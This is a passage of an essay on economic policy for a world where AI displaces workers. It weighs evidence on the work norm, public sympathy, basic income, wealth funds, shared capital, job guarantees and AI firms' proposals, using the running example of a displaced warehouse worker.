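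The table probably understates how much people care about pay, because when someone gave top marks to both pay and another reason, Jacobs counted the other reason. The answers are also guesses about a hypothetical offer. Even so, most workers think they would happily give up their job if they kept the salary. But they are imagining leaving while their friends still work and with the option of going back if they got bored, an option Ruth doesn't have.

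### Lack of work or a broken norm

Unemployed people may suffer because they have nothing to do, or because they are breaking a norm of working that almost everyone else follows. Retirement can help distinguish these explanations, because an unemployed man who retires at 63 spends his days much as before, on a similar income, but people no longer expect him to have a job.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a yearly German survey in which people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among 2,115 people who retired from a job, the average was 7.17 before and 7.16 after. Among 696 who retired from long-term unemployment, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47. Adjusted for changes in health, income and family, the gain was about 0.4 points for unemployed men without earlier spells of unemployment, and close to zero for similar women. This fits the idea of a social norm,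 since people have traditionally expected men above all to have a job. Hetschko and colleagues later found an even larger gain among people whose retirement was not their own choice.

The norm to work may not explain the whole gain in satisfaction when unemployed people retire, because a pension is also safer than unemployment benefit and comes without visits to the job centre. In a smaller group of 258 people followed from their last job, average satisfaction was only 6.31 while they were working, 6.25 in unemployment and 6.61 in retirement. Satisfaction fell very little when they lost the job, perhaps because their last year at work was an anxious one or because they were glad to be finished with the labour market.

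Other evidence points to a norm. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) report in *Happiness, Work, and Identity* that unemployment makes people judge their lives more harshly but hardly changes how they feel from day to day. Unemployed people feel sadder than others when doing the same thing, but they spend more of the day on things they enjoy. They may judge their lives more harshly because they compare them with the lives they think they ought to have.

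The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy where more people around them were also out of work. Other researchers have found a similar pattern in Germany, Australia and South Africa. In Switzerland, Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive used votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly people in each area believed that one should work. The gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs was smaller where fewer people had voted for the cuts.

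Marienthal and the Rohingya camps are evidence that being without work hurts people for reasons beyond breaking a social norm. Hardly anyone in either place had regular work, yet the villagers sank into apathy and the refugees felt better once they had a job. But both groups were poor, and both had grown up expecting to support their families, so they may have judged themselves by the standards of the life they had lost.

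The norm that ties respect to paid work can change, and it has not always held. An English landowner in 1800 would have lost standing by taking a wage, though he also had money, an estate to run and a place in local affairs, which people living on a small grant would lack. Being without a job would probably do much less harm to people's dignity in a society where few people had jobs and everyone was comfortable, but the first generation would suffer most of the harm that remained.

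### Who should stop working first

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask who should give up work first as machines produce more and labour becomes less valuable. They imagine a planner who weighs everyone's wellbeing equally and can allocate both work and goods. The planner gives everyone the same amount of goods, because an extra dollar helps the poorest most. The people whose work adds least to output then stop working first.

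Suppose a surgeon adds $100 an hour to output, a packer adds $10, and each values an hour off at $15. The packer should stop working, because an hour off costs society $10 and is worth $15 to her, but the surgeon should carry on, because her hour off would cost $100. As the country grows richer, an extra dollar matters less to both of them, so they value free time more. Once they value an hour off at more than $100, the surgeon should stop too.

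This is the opposite of a welfare system that pushes the lowest-paid into work, and would even leave the packer better off than the surgeon, since both would have the same goods and the packer would have more free time.

Korinek and Juelfs then allow for people who enjoy their jobs. If the packer likes the company at the warehouse so much that an hour off is worth only $4 to her, society would lose $10 to give her $4, so she should keep working. Someone who enjoys the work more than free time should continue even if it adds nothing to output. Korinek and Juelfs would let people do this while receiving an unconditional income. They see a case for subsidising work only if it benefits others, for example by keeping politics stable, or if people underestimate how much good it does them. People in the Rohingya camps already knew that work did them good and lacked only someone to offer it to them.

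The work norm complicates the order in which people would stop working. The packer would stop while almost everyone else still had a job, which is when people without one face the most disapproval. By the time the surgeon stopped, so many others would have stopped that few people would think less of her. The planner would have to take into account the greater disapproval faced by those who stop first.

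Everyone could work shorter hours instead, as Americans began to do in the 1930s. A reader of Ramamurti's article on a Blue Rose survey, discussed below, suggested this as a response to AI. Nobody would then break the norm, but the country would lose more output. Output would fall by $400 if the packer took 40 hours off, but by $2,200 if she and the surgeon took 20 hours each. A very rich country could afford that, but shorter hours still wouldn't give Ruth a job, because someone who can't operate can't fill the hours a surgeon gives up.

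### Whom the public thinks deserving

Since taxpayers and voters would have to approve any payment to people without work, it matters whom they feel sorry for. Wim van Oorschot, a Dutch sociologist, studied this in 2000 using a survey that asked the Dutch public about 29 groups in need. He identified five things that people consider:

- whether those in need could have avoided it (control)
- how great the need is
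- whether they belong to the same community (identity)
- whether they seem grateful and cooperative (attitude)
- whether they have contributed in the past or may do so later (reciprocity)

Sympathy depended most on control, meaning how far people were seen as responsible for their own need. In a later study of 23 European countries, van Oorschot found much the same ranking almost everywhere. People were most concerned about the old, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and least about immigrants.

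In 2014 Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen tested how far judgements of welfare recipients depend on a country's culture by asking Danes and Americans about a man on welfare. Without further details, the Danes were much more supportive. They then told some respondents that the man had always worked, had been injured in a work accident and wanted to return, and told others that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and did not want one. With those details, Danes and Americans gave nearly the same answers, favourable to the first man and unfavourable to the second.

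A translator who worked for twenty years before AI took her clients is close to the first man. She has paid taxes, and people can see that she didn't choose her situation. A 22-year-old whom nobody has ever hired is healthy and has never had a regular job, which matches half of the description of the second man. He may badly want to work, but he has no redundancy letter as evidence that he would work if he could.

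The shortfall in American office jobs has come mostly from reduced hiring. If AI also acts mainly by reducing hiring, the first people without labour to sell will be young people who have never worked, for whom the public has least sympathy. Their share of the total would grow over time as displaced workers reached pension age and more young people took their place.

The public readily supports disabled people who have never worked, because they plainly can't help it. If half of all young people were out of work, few parents would think their own children were to blame. Sympathy for the unemployed might therefore be weakest in the early years, when most healthy people can still find a job and it is easy to assume the rest aren't trying. Ruth will depend less on sympathy if people like her have enough votes.

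### Jobs or income support

The poll that Bruenig cited comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people online in March. It found that 54 per cent of Americans favoured creating jobs, 17 per cent favoured direct income support, 15 per cent wanted no government action and 14 per cent weren't sure. Supporters of Donald Trump preferred jobs to income support by 51 to 13 per cent and supporters of Kamala Harris by 57 to 21 per cent, so this is one of the few questions about AI and the economy on which party makes little difference.

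*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, calls the report a Democratic messaging document. The report's last slide does measure which videos about AI win votes for Democrats, which is a good reason to be careful with its conclusions. But that doesn't explain why a Democratic firm would want to find so little support for welfare payments.

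The wording is a bigger problem, because respondents had to choose between "good-paying jobs" and enough money to meet basic needs, so the jobs option also promised a higher income. Support for payments looks much stronger when pollsters ask about them separately. An opinion article in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reports a Heartland/Rasmussen survey in which 62 per cent of voters, and 60 per cent of conservatives, backed a basic income for every American, paid for by a tax on technology companies. IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State* summarises an analysis of an OECD survey in which people who worried about AI and jobs were more likely to support a basic income or a tax on robots.

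The Blue Rose question also assumed that the government could create good jobs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a separate Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Even then, respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Most thought jobs provide dignity and purpose, and fewer than 30 per cent welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead, even among the young and non-voters. The largest group also thought every citizen should own an equal share of the robots.

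People who have always lived on wages may be poor judges of life without them, but a government would have to win their votes. Whether a guaranteed job is a good use of public money depends on the job. Suppose the state would otherwise give Ruth $30,000 a year. If it instead paid her that amount to visit lonely old people, and spent $8,000 organising the visits, the job would cost $8,000 more than the grant. It would still be the better choice if the visits were worth $10,000 to the people she saw, even before counting what the job did for Ruth. If the state paid her to fill in forms that nobody read, the good it did her would have to justify the extra $8,000, and Elster would expect her to realise that the work was useless.

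## Claims on wealth that do not depend on work

A guaranteed job would pay Ruth only while she turned up for it. The state could instead give her a claim on the country's income, or on the machines that produce it, which she would keep whether or not she worked.

### From cash to ownership

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would earn most of the income. Under a *universal basic income*, the state taxes people and companies and pays everyone the same regular sum. Recipients would have no say over this capital beyond their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate its owners.

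A *sovereign wealth fund* gives citizens somewhat more control. The state owns shares in companies and pays out the dividends. As a shareholder, it can vote at company meetings, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad to avoid tax. *Universal basic capital* gives each citizen shares in their own name. Citizens collect the dividends and vote themselves, though the state might forbid them to sell.

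Trammell and Ho also describe universal basic services, which would add free food and housing to the health care and schooling that Norway and Sweden already provide. Guaranteed jobs give workers a wage but no control over capital.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of giving people cash and letting them buy shares if they want them. People used to living on wages may save too little, and the state can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Concentrated ownership could also endanger everyone, because in a world of drones that build more drones, the richest could force their will on the rest. This last reason is the strongest argument for handing out capital, since people deciding how much to save have little reason to consider how their savings would protect their neighbours.

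### The cost of $1,000 a month

In a country about as rich as the United States, with output of $90,000 a year per resident, paying everyone, including children, $1,000 a month would cost $12,000 a year per person, or 13.3 per cent of output. That is more than two and a half times the share of output the United States spends on Social Security. If the first $12,000 a year of each public pension counted towards the payment, the extra cost would be lower by nearly 3 percentage points of output.

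Much of the money would go back to the state. If a flat tax of 13.3 per cent on all income paid for the scheme, someone with $45,000 would pay $6,000 and receive $12,000. The owner of Ruth's old warehouse, with $2 million, would pay about $267,000. Friedman's negative income tax could leave each person with the same income as this scheme by sending the first person $6,000 and not taxing her. It would move less money through the budget, but taxpayers may resent a payment that only poorer people receive.

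A payment of $12,000 a year to each resident would give a family of four $48,000, well above the American poverty line, but a person living alone would get only about three quarters of the $16,330 line for one person. A fund that earned 4 per cent a year after inflation could pay this amount if it held $300,000 for each resident.

| Yearly payment | Output per head | Cost as a share of output | Fund per head | Fund in years of output |
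|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $90,000 | 13.3% | $300,000 | 3.3 |
| $16,330 | $90,000 | 18.1% | $408,000 | 4.5 |
| $12,000 | $270,000 | 4.4% | $300,000 | 1.1 |
| $16,330 | $270,000 | 6.0% | $408,000 | 1.5 |

A fund that paid 340 million Americans $12,000 each a year from a 4 per cent return would need about $102 trillion. All listed American companies together were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, and the government put 3 per cent of output into the fund each year and reinvested the returns, the fund would reach that size in about 37 years. Norway already has a national fund worth over $350,000 for each Norwegian, but spends the returns on public services.

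If a fund pays out its whole return, the payment stays at $12,000 while everyone else's income rises. To raise the payment by 2 per cent a year, the fund could pay out only half its return, so it would have to start twice as large.

Automation could make either scheme more affordable by raising output, but it would also change what governments can tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that revenue from wages may shrink just when people most need support. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that if the state kept collecting about 15 per cent of AI profits, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation for that revenue to fund a basic income of 11 per cent of output. Collecting a third of the profits would halve this threshold. Strong competition between AI companies would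 raise it by cutting their profits. Bruenig points out that customers can easily switch models, which would make it harder to support Ruth from AI profits. The gains would instead reach consumers as lower prices, and the state might have to tax spending to collect a share.

Free services can cost much less than cash payments. In 2017 researchers at University College London estimated that Britain could add free food and housing for those in most need, local buses, and basic phone and internet access for 2.3 per cent of output. The estimate is low mainly because most people would still buy their own food and housing, and it would rise if most people had no wages. Free services also have an advantage over cash when housing is scarce. If everyone has $1,000 more to spend and landlords raise rents, the money buys less, but people in free flats keep the same housing.

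Individual capital takes the longest to build. The United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At 4 per cent a year, that would grow to about $2,000 by the age of 18 and then pay $81 a year. An income of $12,000 a year would require $300,000, and to provide that by the age of 18 the state would have to deposit $148,000 at birth. Doing so for every American baby would cost about 1.7 per cent of output a year. A scheme that starts at birth would also give nothing to Ruth, who is 45.

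### Trials of unconditional cash

The largest American trial tested payments of this size on people who could work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit group that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, recruited 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years it paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month and the rest $50 a month. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that those who got $1,000 worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the others, or about 70 hours a year. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some of the gains in wellbeing faded after the first year.

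The trial is good evidence that $1,000 a month wouldn't lead most workers to quit, but poor evidence about a society without wages. Most recipients could add the money to their pay, whereas Ruth would have nothing else. Recipients knew the payments would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been rash. They also lived among people who still had jobs, and donors funded the payments, so the trial could not show how landlords, taxpayers or voters would react if everyone received the money.

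In December 2010 Iran's government raised the prices of fuel and bread and began paying almost every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments equalled 29 per cent of the median household's income. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no sign that the payments led adults in general to work less. Most Iranian families still lived on earnings.

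### What a later government could take away

Iran's government left the amount of its payment unchanged for over a decade, and by 2022 inflation had removed about nine tenths of its value. Governments can shrink any basic income without abolishing it, and Alaska's legislators have shown that the same is true of a dividend from a public fund.

Shares in a person's own name have better legal protection than Social Security benefits, at least in the United States. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right in their benefits, and upheld the decision to stop paying a pensioner whom the government had deported for past membership of the Communist Party. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, so Congress could tax a shareholder's dividends but couldn't simply cancel the shares.

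People with a claim on wealth could still lose it, most easily by selling it. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who were short of money sold theirs for between a few dollars and about $20, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry.

When Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971, it gave about 80,000 people shares in new companies that owned land and money on their behalf, and barred them from selling for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it but let each company's shareholders vote to lift it. The ban kept the companies in Native hands, but children born after 1971 got no shares unless existing shareholders voted to include them. A country where most people lived on capital would have to provide for each new generation.

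Companies can also shrink a small owner's stake by *dilution*. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a million shares, each worth $100. Its managers then sell themselves a million new shares for $20 each. The company is now worth $120 million, but it has two million shares, so each is worth $60. Ruth's shares have lost 40 per cent of their value. Good company law forbids this, but she would rely on lawmakers and judges to enforce it.

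Governments sometimes seize property outright. In 2008 Argentina took over the private pension accounts of more than nine million people and promised them state pensions instead. In 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asian minority ninety days to leave and handed their shops and factories to his supporters. Uganda's Asians had owned much of the country's commerce but lacked the political power to defend it. People who own shares but whose work and military service nobody needs might be in a similar position, though if they were a majority and could still vote, they would have a protection that Uganda's Asians lacked.

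Trammell and Ho consider a physical safeguard in place of a legal one. The state could give each citizen some machines and a *kill switch* that can shut them down or destroy them. Using it would work like a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that mistakes with it could be extremely dangerous. The safeguard would also need constant upkeep. If citizens could switch off a third of a country's machines, and the owners of the rest doubled their stock every year while the citizens' stock stayed the same, after five years citizens could switch off only about a sixty-fifth of the total.

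They also think the fear that payments will collapse "may be too fatalistic", since every developed country already supports many people whose work has little market value. They explain this by arguing that taxpayers punish cheats. Each rich person pays partly because the others fund the courts that would pursue him, so the arrangement holds as long as most of them expect it to. Owning shares would not remove this risk for Ruth, because courts protect shares too, and the rich could stop funding the courts.

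### Owner, client or employee

Conservatives worry that a basic income harms the people who get it. The American Enterprise Institute's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) makes that complaint in its title. Ruth would depend on her basic income, but she also depended on the warehouse when it employed her, and its owner depends on courts to keep her out of it. It matters more whether other people can stop the money and whether they see it as hers.

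A dividend has an advantage over a benefit in the standing it gives recipients. Few people think of someone with inherited shares as a dependant, though she has done no more to earn her income than a claimant has. Free services confer equal standing when rich and poor use the same hospitals, but not when the state runs separate canteens for people who can't afford food.

Nominal ownership may not give people much influence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes Rudolf Laine's best-case scenario for shared AI wealth, "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In that scenario, everyone would live well, but people without a lot of capital would be unable to affect the wider world.

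Supporters of guaranteed jobs think work matters more than income or ownership. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects even policies that are neutral about whether people work, and calls for governments to steer AI towards improving jobs and to create new ones where AI destroys them. This would suit Ruth if the new jobs involved real work.

In 2020 the Austrian employment service began a trial of guaranteed jobs in the municipality around Marienthal, a village that lost its factory in 1929. It offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year. Some took subsidised jobs with private employers, while others restored furniture or looked after public gardens. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner split the first 62 participants at random into an early and a late group. Those who started early had higher incomes, felt more secure and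 more respected, and had more contact with other people. Their physical health did not change.

A public jobs programme would be hard to run on the scale required. If a third of American workers lost their jobs, about 55 million people would need new ones. At $30,000 in pay and $8,000 in running costs each, the programme would cost about 6.8 per cent of output. That is half the cost of the basic income, because only people who took the jobs would be paid. But the largest American jobs programme of the 1930s employed about 3.3 million people at its peak. Officials who had to create more than fifteen times as many jobs would surely create some with as little real work as those in Kuwait's ministries. People too ill to work would also still need a grant.

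A government can easily withdraw a job guarantee. In 2005 an Indian law gave every rural household the right to 100 days of paid work a year. In December 2025 parliament replaced it with a law that promises 125 days but caps central government spending in each state.

### Common ownership or private shares

Socialists want the public to own AI itself, and Ferguson's argument about inherited wealth applies especially well to it. Companies trained their models on what billions of people had written, drawn and recorded, so people who hold no shares created much of the value. Socialists also doubt that distributing shares widely would give people control over companies. Someone who owns one 300-millionth of a company has no reason to read its accounts, and managers and large investors would still decide whom to replace and what to build. A public owner could accept lower profits to keep a service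 running or to slow layoffs.

In *Being against capitalism isn't enough*, Beggs, Burgis and Sunkara (2026) ask why democracy should be good for governments but not for workplaces. Many socialists would give workers control of the firms that employ them. That would not help Ruth, because the automated warehouse has almost no workers left to vote, so in her case common ownership has to mean ownership by citizens.

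The main argument for private shares is the danger of a single owner. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek quoted the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky, who wrote that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation". A government that owned all the machines and paid everyone's income could threaten its critics in the same way. Officials may also steal. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from Malaysia's state investment fund between 2009 and 2015. If people hold their own shares, no single official controls everyone's income.

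John Roemer's *A Future for Socialism* (1994) proposes a compromise between full state ownership and freely tradable shares. Every adult would receive coupons to spend on shares, which would provide an income. People could exchange one company's shares for another's but never sell them for money, so nobody could buy up their neighbours' stakes. At death the shares would go back to the state, which would issue new coupons to the young. This seems better suited to people without wages than either alternative, because it prevents poor people from selling their shares out of need and provides for those born later.

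For other people to gain a stake in companies, existing owners have to give up part of theirs. In 1976 Rudolf Meidner, a Swedish trade union economist, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits each year to funds run by the unions, which would have gradually diluted the existing owners' stakes. A company earning 10 per cent on its value would have issued 2 per cent more shares a year, and the funds would have owned half of it after about 35 years. Sweden's unions were among the strongest in the world at the time, but business owners marched against the plan, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

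### What AI companies propose

Several people who run AI companies now support paying people an income or giving the public a stake in the wealth from AI. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who would fund long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that cash alone would not be enough and that citizens should own part of the wealth from AI. He suggests public wealth funds or giving everyone a share of computing power.

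Anthropic (2026) has set out a fuller plan for the United States, with steps that depend on the unemployment rate. With unemployment near 5 per cent, it would extend the new investment accounts towards all working-age adults and let them hold shares in AI companies. It argues that this has to start early because the money needs time to grow.

If unemployment reached about 10 per cent, Anthropic would automatically extend unemployment insurance and add monthly payments for people whose insurance had run out. Young people who had never found a job could also claim after documenting a job search, and anyone who took a job in a field short of workers, such as elderly care, would get more. This would cover a healthy 22-year-old whom nobody has hired and who gets very little under American law. But if hardly anyone were hiring, documenting the search would be mostly a formality. Anthropic would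 also support rules to slow the pace at which firms replace staff, as long as the rules applied to every firm.

Anthropic thinks that if unemployment rose above its historical peak (about 25 per cent in the United States), benefits should move towards the same floor for everyone instead of following past wages. It lists basic income, wealth funds, worker shareholdings and taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible next steps, but says it isn't yet ready to advocate any of them. The plan is therefore less definite about Ruth's case than about unemployment that existing programmes could largely handle. Anthropic also warns that some of its early measures could make matters worse later by tying income more closely to jobs.

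*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, judges eleven policies by whether they give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, hold up across different economic futures and are feasible. A policy that holds up across economic futures could still be ended by a hostile government, and none of the four criteria concerns people abroad. The essay appears on the DeepMind Institute's site, whose articles do not represent Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

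A related DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses twenty-four measures with an automated multi-agent system and recommends starting with a negative income tax. Its attraction is that it costs little while most people have wages and pays more as their earnings fall, without a new law. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who model AI's effect on American public debt, likewise favour policies that work across many scenarios.

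Critics distrust offers that come from the companies themselves. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the plans "cannot work", because people generally win social contracts by forcing them on the powerful. Sweden's funds partly support this, since workers there could get only as much as they could defend. Ethan Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that AI companies may also want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that paid its voters from AI dividends would lose money whenever it restrained the industry, so a public stake could protect the companies as much as the public.

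### People in other countries

None of these designs would pay people in other countries unless someone chose to extend it to them. Mureithi (2026) points out in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have many people in customer service and data work that AI can increasingly do. A tax on AI profits would mostly raise money for the countries where the companies are based. Anthropic adds that only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection, so many governments would also lack a way to pay out money quickly.

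A wealth fund can own companies anywhere. Norway's holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and Malawi could in principle invest abroad too. But even a payment of $3 a day, adjusted for purchasing power (about $1 at market exchange rates), would need a fund of some $9,100 per Malawian. That is about eighteen years of Malawi's output, compared with 3.3 years of American output for the American fund.

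Charities can pay people abroad directly. GiveDirectly, an American charity, promised some Kenyan villagers about $0.75 a day for twelve years, starting in 2018. After two years, researchers found that recipients were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage work to their own small businesses. The payments are gifts, and the villagers cannot make the donors continue them.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by researchers at Oxford, proposes a more binding commitment, in which AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, while the chance of ever having to pay still seems small. The threshold might be 1 per cent of world output. If a company had promised a fifth of its profits above that level and then made $3 trillion in profit in a year, it would owe roughly $370 billion, or about $450 for each person in extreme poverty. Collecting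 the money would depend on courts in the company's own country, whose government might prefer to keep it at home.
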